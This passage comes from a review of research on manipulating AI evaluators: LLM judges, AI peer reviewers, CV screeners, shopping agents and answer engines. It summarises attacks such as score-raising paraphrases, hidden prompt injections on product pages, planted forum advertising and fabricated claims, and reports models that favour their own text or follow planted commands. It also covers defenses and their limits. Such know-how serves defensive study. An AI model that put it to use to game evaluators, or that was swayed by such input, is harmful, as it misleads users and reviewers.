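This probably happens because some judges solve the question themselves instead of grading the submitted answer. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes this tendency as stronger in larger models. The explanation fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that removing the question from the judge's prompt greatly reduced the problem. Asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help.

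The researchers also largely fixed the problem by cutting 20,000 solutions down to their first sentence, labeling them as wrong and adding them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Two open models trained on this mixture rejected nearly all the empty answers, and the smaller one still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. The larger model still accepted one punctuation mark 5.1% of the time on one set of questions. The fix also doesn't address well-written wrong answers.

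### Rewording a paper

Gal's team raised AI review scores by rewriting papers' abstracts. The experiment used 80 papers that conferences had rejected and 20 that *Nature Communications* had published. In each of five rounds, software typically wrote four new abstracts, had an AI reviewer score the paper six times with each one, and kept the best. The rest of the paper, about 96.5% of the text in the conference submissions, stayed the same.

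The team tried a close paraphrase, a fresh abstract written from a summary of the paper, and an exaggerated abstract. The fresh abstract worked best. About 38% of the rejected papers had a statistically significant rise in score with the best of the three versions. Even if rewording had no effect, about 14% of papers would pass this test by chance in at least one of three tries (1 − 0.95³), so the effect is real but smaller than 38% suggests. The gains of 1.31 and 0.88 points given earlier apply only to papers whose scores rose significantly, and most papers gained less or nothing.

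Success was highest, at more than 50%, for papers that the AI reviewer had originally rejected outright. Some of this could be chance, because a paper that happens to get unusually harsh scores the first time will tend to score higher the next time, whatever its abstract says. Ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than ratings for presentation, although the papers' experiments had not changed.

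Abstracts tailored to one model also raised scores from others, though less often, so authors don't need to know which model will review their paper. The effect was weaker on the *Nature Communications* papers. Scores rose significantly for 20% of them with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and for 5% (one paper) with GPT 5.4 Mini. These papers are about twice as long, so the abstract makes up less of the text.

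A single rewrite by a model can raise the score an AI reviewer gives a paper. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a model the full text of a paper and its AI review and asked for a new version, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper. Across 60 papers and 24 combinations of prompts and models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. Some rewrites also added interpretations that the results didn't support, so a paper's score could rise even as the paper became less accurate.

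*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026) checked more directly that the meaning stayed the same. Three PhD students compared 64 original abstracts with their paraphrases and rated the match at 1.7 to 1.8 out of 2 on average. The method showed a model its earlier paraphrases and their scores, then asked for a higher-scoring one, repeating this for 32 rounds. Papers in the ICLR 2025 format scored 4.2 unchanged, 4.6 with the best ordinary paraphrase, and between 5.2 and 6.4 with paraphrases refined this way.

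### How AI reviewers compare with human reviewers

Kaneko also compared these scores with the ones that ICLR's human reviewers had given. The AI reviewers scored the original papers 0.4 points lower than the human reviewers had, but scored the refined versions roughly one to two points higher. The human reviewers never saw the refined versions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new wording would have swayed them too.

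AI reviewers are usually more generous than people. In the experiment by Baumann and colleagues, GPT reviewers gave papers 7.3 on average and Claude reviewers gave 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. AI scores correlated only weakly with human scores (0.15), but more strongly with scores from other AI reviewers (0.49). Kaneko found that people scored unedited papers higher than AI reviewers did, because the study included only papers to which AI reviewers had given low scores.

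Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI review scores predicted acceptance at ICLR 2026. They used 8,015 papers that had at least one human review and one that a detection tool classed as fully AI-written. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher human score about 82% of the time and the higher AI score about 71% of the time.

Human reviewers have two advantages in this comparison. The people who made the decisions had read the reviews, so the human scores helped produce the outcomes they were used to predict. Most papers probably also had more human reviews than AI ones, which makes the human average more stable. The comparison therefore shows which scores better matched the conference's decisions, not which better judged the science.

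### CVs written by the evaluator's own model

Many applicants now write their CVs with a language model, and some employers screen them with one. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether models favor their own writing. The researchers took 2,245 CVs that people had written before language models became common, and had each model write a new opening summary for every CV, based on the rest of its text. The model then chose between its own summary and the applicant's. The researchers randomized the order and kept the new summaries within a typical length, so neither position nor length should explain the results.

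They defined the bias as a difference between two rates:

self-preference = *P*(chooses its own summary) − *P*(chooses the other summary)

The model must choose one summary, so a value of 82% means it picked its own 91% of the time and the applicant's 9%. After the researchers adjusted for features such as vocabulary and tone, the value ranged from 67% to 82% for the larger models, with GPT-4o highest, and was 28% for the small model Mistral-7B. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B still preferred their own summaries even when human judges thought the applicant's was better. The preference was weaker but still present when the model had only polished the applicant's text.

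Much of this apparent "self-preference" may be a general preference for AI-written text, which would also lead a judge to choose its own summary over a person's. When the models compared their own summaries with those of other models, DeepSeek-V3's adjusted preference for its own was only 12% to 15.5%. Llama showed little preference, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. When Xu and colleagues used human verdicts to measure quality, they found no significant self-preference between models. An applicant may therefore gain from using any good model, and it may not matter much whether the employer uses the same one.

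To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. Each pool had five candidates, who each appeared twice, once with a summary written by a human and once with one written by the evaluating model. The model chose four of the ten CVs, so a fair process would pick two of each kind on average. CVs with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

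Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, they told the evaluator to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the other, they had it vote alongside two small Llama models that showed little self-preference.

| Self-preference | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction to ignore the source | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Vote with two small models | 30% | 23% | 29% |

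Random votes would achieve much of the bias reduction that makes the vote look like the better remedy. If the two small models guessed at random, they would both disagree with the evaluator, and so overrule it, a quarter of the time. GPT-4o's share of choices for its own summaries would fall from 91% to 70.5%, cutting the bias from 82% to 41%. But random votes would overrule the evaluator's good judgments just as often. The bias figures don't show whether the panel still recognizes the stronger candidate, which an employer would need to know before adopting this remedy.

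### Position, badges and descriptions in an online shop

Some AI systems, called shopping agents, now choose products for customers. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to find out what influences these agents. Each page showed eight real Amazon products of one type, such as staplers or toothpaste, in two rows of four. They randomly changed the products' positions, badges, prices, ratings and review counts, then asked an agent to pick one for a typical person.

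They analyzed the choices with a model that gives every product a score *U*, which adds up the effects of all these features:

*P*(product is chosen) = *e*^*U* / [sum of *e*^*U* over all eight products]

A feature with an effect of *b* multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by *e*^*b*. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge, which the shop awards, had an effect of 1.06, so it multiplied the odds by 2.89. The badge would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 24.3%. The table shows how other changes would affect the same product. The first row applies the formula to the researchers' estimates.

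| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

All three agents favored the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the last two. When Norman and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 judge pairs of answers, position had almost no effect on its choices (0.008), which suggests that low position bias in one task does not carry over to another.

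These effects change the value of advertising. If an ad moved a product from the bottom row to the top but added the "Sponsored" label, then on the same estimates Claude's chance of choosing it would rise from 10% to about 25%, while Gemini's would barely change, from 10% to 10.8%.

Position still affected the agents' choices when they received a plain list of product data instead of a web page, and telling them to ignore position did not help much. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its bias from the bottom row to the top, so sellers who had adapted to the old version would have had to adapt again.

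Allouah and colleagues also tested what one seller could gain by changing only a product's description. They gave a second model the shop page and every product's sales share, and asked it to write a description that would appeal to the agent without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the shopping agent, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. The change was not statistically significant in 18 of the 24 combinations of agent and product type. In the other six, the share rose by between 9 and 24 points.

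A seller who tries this once will therefore probably see little benefit, but one who can test many versions may find a description that works well. CORE, the method Jin and colleagues used to push last-placed Amazon products to the top, depended on such testing. Allouah and colleagues didn't test human shoppers for comparison, but they note that people also respond to position and badges, so the direction of these effects is not unique to AI.

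### When sellers have agents too

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which both customers and businesses use AI agents. The customers were looking for Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one.

The order of businesses in the search results made little difference to the leading models, but the order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. In the most balanced case, where GPT-4.1 was choosing a contractor, it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

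The paper describes this as an advantage of 10 to 30 times for "response speed over quality". That may overstate the result. In the related test of search order, the three businesses were identical. If the offers in this test were also equally good, a customer would lose nothing by taking the first. The result shows that speed decides between equally good offers, which a seller could exploit by answering faster. It doesn't show how much worse a fast offer can be and still win.

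Other results suggest that agents miss better offers. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the value customers got from their purchases fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early, poor offer.

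The researchers also added fake awards, invented reviews and warnings about competitors to some businesses' descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two small open models sent more payments to those businesses. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers invented the businesses, so the effects may be larger or smaller for current agents in real shops.

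### Cheap signals

In most of these cases, the evaluator relies on a feature that usually accompanies quality but is easy to change. A clear CV summary used to be some evidence of a careful applicant because writing one took effort, but a language model can now produce one in seconds. In the peer review experiments, a better score cost between $0.25 and $1, far less than adding an experiment to the paper would.

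The submitter's control over a feature matters as much as the effort or money the feature takes. Authors choose every word of their abstracts, but sellers can't award their own products an "Overall Pick" badge. An evaluator can reasonably trust the badge more than the seller's description, provided it can tell a real badge from the words "top rated" in the seller's text. Product ratings fall between the two, since customers write the reviews but sellers can buy fake ones. A gain of 0.1 stars raised a product's chances of being chosen by at least half with all three shopping agents, which gives sellers a new reason to buy fake reviews.

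The operator usually controls the order in which an evaluator sees items. The operator can show them in several orders and combine the verdicts, which removes most of a submitter's advantage from being first. The effect of wording has no equally simple fix, because the evaluator has to read the words to judge the substance.

### Where AI judges do better than people

According to Baumann and colleagues, participants in the AAAI conference's 2026 trial of AI reviews preferred them to human reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points that nobody had considered. But the participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors.

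Model judges have become much better at recognizing correct answers. Norman and colleagues found that on JudgeBench, a set of problems that includes mathematics and coding, GPT-4o agreed with the correct verdict 67% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96% of the time. A judge that can check a calculation doesn't need to rely as much on how confident the answer sounds. But much of what makes a research paper valuable, such as the importance of its question, can't be checked this way.

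Human reviewers are also inconsistent. Experiments at the NeurIPS conference found that other reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Baumann and colleagues reply that human reviewers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when several people review a paper, whereas AI reviewers tend to make the same ones. An author who learns to please one human reviewer gains little with the next, but in Baumann and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of rewrite raised scores from all three AI reviewers.

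In 2025, ICLR tested an AI tool that helped human reviewers by commenting on their draft reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received its feedback revised their reviews. Authors have little reason to write for a tool like this, because it doesn't score their papers.

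## What happens when everyone optimizes

Most of the experiments described so far changed one page, paper or product and left its competitors alone. In practice, competitors copy a method that works. Once they all use it, the feature it changes does little to help an evaluator pick the best submission. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their goal. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school used the number of books to choose its students, parents could get their children in by buying books that nobody reads.

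### Who pays when an evaluator becomes stricter

Hardt and colleagues describe the problem as a game. An evaluator publishes a rule that accepts some submissions and rejects others. Each party then decides whether to change its submission from *x* to *x*′, at a cost *c*(*x*, *x*′). If acceptance brings a benefit *b*, a rejected party makes the change when the rule accepts *x*′ and:

*c*(*x*, *x*′) < *b*

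Suppose a model in an online shop scores antivirus products out of 100 based on their descriptions and shortlists every product that reaches a threshold. With plain descriptions, six products would score 38, 44, 47, 52, 55 and 63, and the three above 50 deserve a place. A place is worth $1,000 to a seller. Rewriting a description costs $100 for each point it adds to the score and doesn't improve the product.

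| Threshold | Poor products shortlisted | Products judged correctly | Average cost to sellers of good products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 4 of 6 | $0 |
| 55 | 1 | 5 of 6 | $100 |
| 60 | 0 | 6 of 6 | $433 |

At a threshold of 50, the sellers of the products at 44 and 47 pay $600 and $300 to get in. The seller at 38 would have to pay $1,200, so it stays out. Raising the threshold to 60 keeps out all three poor products, because even the best of them would need $1,300 of rewriting. But the sellers at 52 and 55 now have to pay $800 and $500 for places they deserved anyway.

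Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that this trade-off holds for a broad class of costs. When an evaluator tightens its rule against gaming to become more accurate, deserving parties pay more. The burden can also fall hardest on disadvantaged groups. If the product at 52 came from a small firm that paid $150 per point, reaching 60 would cost it $1,200, and a good product would drop off the shortlist. Milli and colleagues therefore argue that the most accurate rule is not always the best, and that evaluators should consider intermediate thresholds.

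### When optimizing leads to a better product

Rewriting never improved a product in that example, but some kinds of optimization do. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when an evaluation rule can make real improvement the best strategy. Their main example is a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. Studying may raise each grade more slowly than cheating or copying would, but it raises both.

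An antivirus maker might face a similar choice. Suppose an evaluator can use customer ratings and a laboratory's test score. An hour spent improving the product raises each by 2 points. An hour spent arranging fake reviews raises only the rating, by 3 points, and an hour spent tuning the software to the laboratory's known test files raises only the test score, also by 3. If the evaluator uses ratings alone, faking reviews adds 3 points an hour and improving the product adds 2. If it sums the rating and the test score, improving the product adds 4 points an hour and either trick adds 3.

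In general, some rule can make improving the product worthwhile if:

*g*₁/*f*₁ + *g*₂/*f*₂ ≥ 1

Here *g* is what an hour of real improvement adds to a signal, and *f* is what an hour of faking adds. In the example the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or 1.33. If each trick earned 5 points an hour, the sum would fall to 0.8. The maker could then replace an hour of real work with 0.4 hours of each trick, get the same signals and have 12 minutes left over, so no choice of weights could make the real work worthwhile for the maker.

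If only fake reviews became that easy, the sum would be 2/5 + 2/3, or 1.07, and a suitable rule would still exist. Equal weights would no longer work, though, because the evaluator would have to give the laboratory score between 1.5 and 2 times the weight of the ratings. Language models make reviews and polished descriptions easier to produce, so they push evaluators to give more weight to measures like the laboratory score. An operator who uses a language model as the evaluator can't set such weights exactly, and shopping agents largely ignored even a simple instruction to disregard a product's position.

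These models assume that parties know the rule, which *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) calls a key assumption in this line of research. Answer engines don't publish their rules. But Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often learn a rule by watching the decisions it produces, as AutoGEO did when it extracted engines' preferences from their answers. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favors insiders who know how the system works.

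### Authors imitate whoever ranks first

When authors can see the rankings but not the rule behind them, the top-ranked page is the obvious clue to that rule. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, ran a contest among 52 students to see how authors respond to rankings. For each of 31 search queries, five or six students wrote texts of up to 150 words, and a program ranked the texts. In each of eight rounds, the students saw the ranking and one another's texts, then revised their own. They earned course credit for ranking highly but didn't know what the program measured.

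Students who lost made their texts more like the winners'. In texts that lost at least four rounds in a row before winning, the share of query words moved toward the winners' level, whether it had started above or below it. Other features followed the same pattern. Software that tracked these changes, without knowing the ranking rule, predicted with 87.8% accuracy whether a losing text would win the next round. Guessing that every losing text would lose again was 75.3% accurate.

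Raifer and colleagues also showed why imitation makes sense. Suppose an author believes that a page ranks lower the further it is from one ideal length. If a 140-word page beats the author's 100-word page, the ideal can't be below 100 words. Shortening the page would be pointless, so the author makes it longer, closer to the winner's length, while the winner has no reason to change. The program in the contest didn't have a single ideal value for each feature, but the students behaved as if it did.

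This strategy is less reliable when an author wants one page to rank for several queries, which may be necessary when an answer engine rewrites a user's question into several searches. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) found that competition among such authors may have no stable outcome.

Language models imitate winners too. In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) had small open models compete as authors for 30 rounds on each of 30 queries. The models' texts were more alike than those of students who had competed for seven rounds. In contests between five authors using Google's Gemma 2, about half of the texts were copies of others by the end.

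Mordo and colleagues conclude that language models reduce diversity more than people do, but the difference they measured was small. After seven rounds with four authors, an average of 3.8 of the four texts were still distinct when students wrote them, compared with 3.6 to 3.75 when models did. All the models in a contest were also the same model with different assigned personas, such as an English teacher or a professional editor, so companies that use different models might produce more varied pages. But the choice of model affected the contests more than the ranking method did, so if an industry relied on one popular writing model, its pages could become more uniform whichever engine they were written for.

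Later models may also be stronger competitors. *RLRF* (2025) reports that models trained on feedback from a ranking system outperformed earlier models that were only prompted.

### What happens when rivals attack too

The ranking contests used conventional ranking programs. Nestaas and colleagues, who used hidden instructions to promote invented cameras on Bing, also tested what happens when several sellers try this on an answer engine at once. They asked Bing Copilot, and Claude 3 Opus through Perplexity, to recommend a product from four competing pages, and varied how many of the pages contained an attack.

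A seller who had not attacked could get more recommendations by joining in, however many rivals were already attacking. But as attacks spread, every seller ended up with fewer recommendations than when nobody attacked. Nestaas and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. Claude often refused to recommend anything when it found several attacks.

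The table shows the pattern for two sellers, using invented numbers. Each cell lists the antivirus maker's recommendations per 100 answers, then its rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Maker holds back** | 80, 80 | 20, 90 |
| **Maker attacks** | 90, 20 | 40, 40 |

Attacking raises the maker's total from 80 to 90 if the rival holds back and from 20 to 40 if the rival also attacks, so the maker gains either way. The rival faces the same choice, so both attack and each ends up with 40, half of what it had at the start.

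Sellers who compete repeatedly might do better. Martinez mentions a 2025 study by Hu that treats these attacks as a prisoner's dilemma repeated indefinitely. Suppose each seller holds back until the other attacks, then attacks forever. With the invented numbers above, a seller that breaks this truce gains 10 recommendations this month and loses 40 in every later month. Holding back is worthwhile for a seller that values next month's recommendations at least 20% as much as this month's. But the truce depends on sellers noticing attacks, which is difficult when the text is invisible, and a new seller can break it at any time.

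The same pattern appeared with plugins. When several news plugins attacked, Claude 3 Opus went back to choosing a neutral one or none at all, while GPT-4 Turbo chose the attackers less often than before. How much the attackers lost varied by model. These models all date from 2024. Newer ones mostly ignore plain commands, but false claims still sway them.

### From one optimizer to ten

Puerto and colleagues tested legitimate rewriting in the same way. They varied the adoption rate (the share of competing parties that use a given method) from one document in ten to all ten. The tests covered their two best methods, a summary at the top of the page and a combined rewrite, on retail products and video games.

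The average gain per adopter fell steadily as more documents used the method and approached zero when all did. Puerto and colleagues describe the contest as zero-sum.

The two studies reached different conclusions largely because one counted recommendations and the other measured changes in rank. An engine can recommend four products, one or none, so attacks can reduce the total number of recommendations, as they did when Claude refused to choose. In a ranking of ten products, however, rises and falls cancel out, so the average change is zero. The gain at full adoption therefore had to be close to zero, as long as the model kept ranking the same number of products. The ranking experiment also showed that the gain fell gradually as adoption spread, so early adopters benefited for a while.

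Puerto and colleagues also left out the cost of rewriting. If ten sellers each pay $50 a month for an optimization tool and end up where they started, each is $50 a month worse off. None can safely cancel, because the other nine would then move ahead. With the fees included, the zero-sum contest is also a prisoner's dilemma, and the sellers' losses go to the companies that sell the tools.

One response is to use a better tool. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, trained a model that reads the competing pages before choosing among 32,768 combinations of 15 rewriting methods. With no rivals optimizing, it raised a page's visibility from 20.0% to 32.6%, compared with 28.0% for the best earlier system. The researchers then used older methods to rewrite up to four of the five pages in each test. Their system's performance declined as more rivals optimized, but more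 slowly than that of the alternatives. None of the rivals used the new system, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its advantage would remain if they did.

### Does the engine's judgment get worse?

Users lose out if rewriting makes the features an engine favors less closely connected to quality, though they might not notice if it only changed which documents ranked highest. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 rounds of rewriting, using documents from C-SEO Bench. In each round, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the documents, and a program found the five features that best distinguished the top 10%. GPT-5.4 mini then rewrote about 29% of the others to match those features more closely, with instructions not to invent facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the documents' quality separately.

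The researchers measured how strongly a document's resemblance to the current winners correlated with its quality. This correlation fell in all six subject areas, by 0.068 on average, and from 0.202 to 0.095 for web questions. When the researchers told the rewriting model to change randomly chosen features instead, the declines were much smaller, so rewriting alone probably doesn't explain the result. But the correlation was weak even at the start, so the winners' features were never a good guide to quality.

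The documents hardly got worse. Their average quality barely changed in several areas and rose for retail products. The answers got worse in one area, web questions, where the share of checklist items they covered fell by about 15 percentage points. In the other five areas, the equivalent score changed by 3.3 points or less.

The CHASE simulation (Content Homogenization under rAnking Signal Exploitation) found little homogenization. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity of competing documents rose by 0.014 at most, and for retail products it fell. This seems to conflict with the ranking contests, in which texts clearly became more alike. Contest authors could borrow a winner's wording and topics, whereas CHASE changed a few measurable features and kept each document's facts. This difference probably explains the apparent conflict, and real publishers can use either approach.

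Engines may also lose useful sources. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* proves that ranking the most relevant documents first, the standard goal of a search engine, can be a poor policy once authors respond to the rankings. Suppose 60% of people who search for antivirus software use Windows and 40% use a Mac. If pages about Windows always rank first, every author has a reason to write about Windows, and Mac users eventually find nothing. Sometimes ranking a Mac page first would serve users slightly worse today but give someone a reason to keep writing for Mac users.

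That result is mathematical, and no comparable measurement exists for answer engines. The closest evidence is the share of AI assistants' citations that Tang and colleagues traced to a Chinese promotional network. That figure covers a single point in time and doesn't show which sources the network's pages replaced or whether the network's share is growing.

The longer-term predictions go well beyond these experiments. Nestaas and colleagues argued in 2024 that economic incentives might make attacks on AI search inevitable and widespread. Khodayari and colleagues found promotional injections on only 139 websites, a minimum count that gives little sign of a general race to hide commands. Ordinary rewriting is probably far more common, but its adoption rate on the live web is unknown. Martinez concludes that existing tests prove that competitors affect one another but don't show where the real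 web will settle. He wants future studies to test several adoption rates, such as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and to measure the effects on both the pages that optimize and those that don't.

### The case for competition

Competition can also make content better. In the student contest that Mordo and colleagues used for comparison, the average quality rating of the top-ranked texts rose from 2.05 to 2.15 out of 3 over seven rounds. The language models' texts scored higher, between 2.3 and 2.7, although raters found them slightly less relevant to the query. Imitation may be part of the benefit, since an author who learns from a winning page that answers the question well may help readers. When the researchers told the models not to copy their rivals, the texts were more varied but received lower ratings for both quality and relevance in most rounds.

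This effect has limits. In the contests between five models, quality declined slightly over 30 rounds. A user who reads one answer based on five good pages also gains little if the pages all contain the same information.

Engines can also change their rules, as Google did with its ranking updates, but CHASE and the ranking contests did not account for this. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) criticizes earlier research for treating optimization as a single move by the publisher, when publishers and engines keep responding to each other. It proposes steering publishers toward changes that also help users, and reports better results for defense and usefulness combined. Martinez describes another model, in which citing and paying creators can keep them producing good content, though this result depends on the model's assumptions.

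But publishers have an advantage in this exchange because they can see whether a rewrite worked, while the engine has to estimate whether it improved the page or only made it look better. If the engine is too lenient, poor pages get through, but stricter standards put honest publishers under the same burden as the sellers at 52 and 55.

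## Technical defenses and how well they have tested

The operator of an answer engine can act against manipulation when it chooses which pages the model reads, while the model reads them, or after the model has written its answer. Every option has a price, such as lost honest pages or slower answers. Test results also depend on whether the attacker knew about the defense. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, warn that attacks adapted to a defense have often overturned its developers' claims. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering from retrieved text.)

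### Blocking pages that anyone can edit

The simplest defense against planted forum posts is to ignore forums. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Co-STORM, one of the three open deep-research systems they studied, by blocking eight user-generated sites for all 176 questions. This stops any attack through those sites, and it seemed to do little harm to the reports. Sources per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2 because Co-STORM didn't search for replacements. The reports' average score, from a model that graded them for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

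The researchers say in their abstract that blocking degrades the reports, but a drop of 0.04 is weak evidence of that. However, they also warn that their measures could miss a real loss. The grades mostly reflect how well the model writes, and the measure of source diversity doesn't fully capture how a forum post differs from an official page. Neither shows whether the reports lost useful first-hand advice.

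An attacker who knew about the block could use a site that isn't on the list, hack a reputable one or publish on a new website. The experiment didn't include such an attacker.

### Looking for suspicious text

A finer filter would keep the forums and remove only the planted text. One common signal is perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = *e*^(−average of ln *P*(word, given the words before it))

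If the model gave every word a 10% chance, the perplexity would be 10. Gibberish has very high perplexity, so a filter can catch strings like those Kumar and Lakkaraju added to product listings.

Zhang and colleagues studied fluent advertising by comparing 300 forum snippets containing a planted sentence with 300 unaltered snippets of the same length. The planted text was less surprising than real posts, so a standard filter, which flags surprising text, would remove real users' comments and keep the advertising. Flagging unusually smooth text instead would help only a little. The best of three measures would rate a planted snippet as more suspicious than a real one 67.5% of the time (an AUROC of 0.675), compared with 50% for guessing.

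*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with whole web pages that GEO software had rewritten. Its perplexity filter flagged 15 of 616 rewritten pages (2.4%) and 252 of 5,544 honest ones (4.5%).

Even a much better detector would make many mistakes, because most retrieved text is honest. Suppose 1% of snippets are planted, and a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of honest snippets. Among 1,000 snippets, it flags 9 of the 10 planted ones and 99 of the 990 honest ones:

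*P*(planted, if flagged) = 9 / (9 + 99) = 8.3%

About 11 of every 12 snippets the detector flags are honest. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than 1% of honest snippets. This problem is easy to overlook in experiments, where planted text is much more common. Planted text made up half of the snippets in Zhang and colleagues' comparison and a tenth of the pages in Li and colleagues' tests.

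An operator could instead ask a language model to judge each snippet. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many model calls this would add but didn't test its accuracy. Checking only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11%, and checking every page would add 33% to 61%. A small, specially trained classifier would need less computing power, but the researchers know of no labeled collection of planted and real posts to train it on. They also expect it to lag behind new methods of manipulation.

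### Detectors trained on false claims

General safety filters offer little protection against false claims in well-written pages. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) tested this with 247 questions, each paired with five web pages. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote one page in two ways. One version improved the organization but kept the facts, as an honest publisher might. The other added a false claim, backed by invented experts or studies and repeated at least three times. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of the false claim from that of better presentation.

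Another model scored each answer 1 if it asserted the false claim, 0.5 if it hedged or gave the truth as well, and 0 if it was correct. The table gives the average as a percentage for three open models.

| Defense | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.5 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5% | 55.9% | 54.7% |
| Granite Guardian | 51.4% | 53.8% | 56.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.8% | 51.4% | 54.3% |
| NeMo self-check | 50.2% | 52.0% | refused almost every question |
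| C-GEO Guard | 30.6% | 29.4% | 27.5% |

IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard look for harmful or unsafe content, which a false claim about a product usually doesn't contain. They removed less than 1% of passages, whether or not one page contained a lie. Llama Guard's average reduction of 5.7% is the largest the paper's abstract reports for an existing defense, but that excludes the self-check from Nvidia's NeMo software, which achieved 9.1% on the two models where it was usable.

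Granite Guardian seemed to make the attack slightly more effective on Llama 4, where 74 answers got worse and 57 improved. The researchers suggest that it removed honest passages that contradicted the false claim, but the difference is small enough that it could also be due to chance.

C-GEO Guard, the researchers' own detector, reduced success by 47.6% on average. It is a small model that turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar passages get similar lists. Training moved passages with false claims away from honest ones and produced a typical embedding for each of eight kinds of manipulation, such as fake citations. The detector then scores a new passage by its closest match:

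score = largest similarity between the passage and any of the eight typical embeddings

The detector removes passages that score at least 0.90. It rarely removed honest publishers' content, taking out 2.3% of unaltered passages and 2.2% of passages from fact-preserving rewrites. The accuracy of answers without false claims barely changed.

C-GEO Guard reportedly blocked 10.3% of the distorting passages, which seems too few to halve the attack's success. But the sample contains about 11 passages per question, almost as many as the model reads, so it probably also includes passages from the four honest pages. If so, the detector must have caught a much larger share of the false ones. False alarms would still be a problem on the open web. If 1% of passages were planted and the detector caught all of them, a 2.3% false alarm rate would mean that only about 31% of the passages it flagged were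 planted.

C-GEO Guard's training examples came from the same process as the test attacks, so Zheng and colleagues also tested it on new attacks. When GPT-5.5 wrote the false pages with the original instructions, the detector cut attack success by 60.4%, but accuracy on honest rewrites fell from 86.8% to 82.6%. When GPT-5.5 followed independently written instructions, the detector cut attack success by only 32%. The researchers didn't test attackers who knew about the detector, and they acknowledge that manual editing or a change of style could weaken it.

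### Demoting pages that have been optimized

Li and colleagues tried to stop pages from gaining citations through rewriting, even when the facts stay the same. For each of 88 test questions, they used seven GEO methods to rewrite one of ten web pages. An attack succeeded if the answer cited the rewritten page.

Their defense, GEO Defender, begins with a reranker, a small model that sorts the ten pages and passes the top five to the main model. The researchers trained it to put honest pages above rewritten ones. They measured how the training changed each page's share of the ranking probability, which adds up to 100% across the ten pages:

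shift = ln(share after training / share before training)

If a page's share falls from 20% to 5%, its shift is ln(0.25), or −1.39. The training rewards a lower shift for rewritten pages than for honest ones. It also penalizes differences among the honest pages' shifts, so that their order stays much the same.

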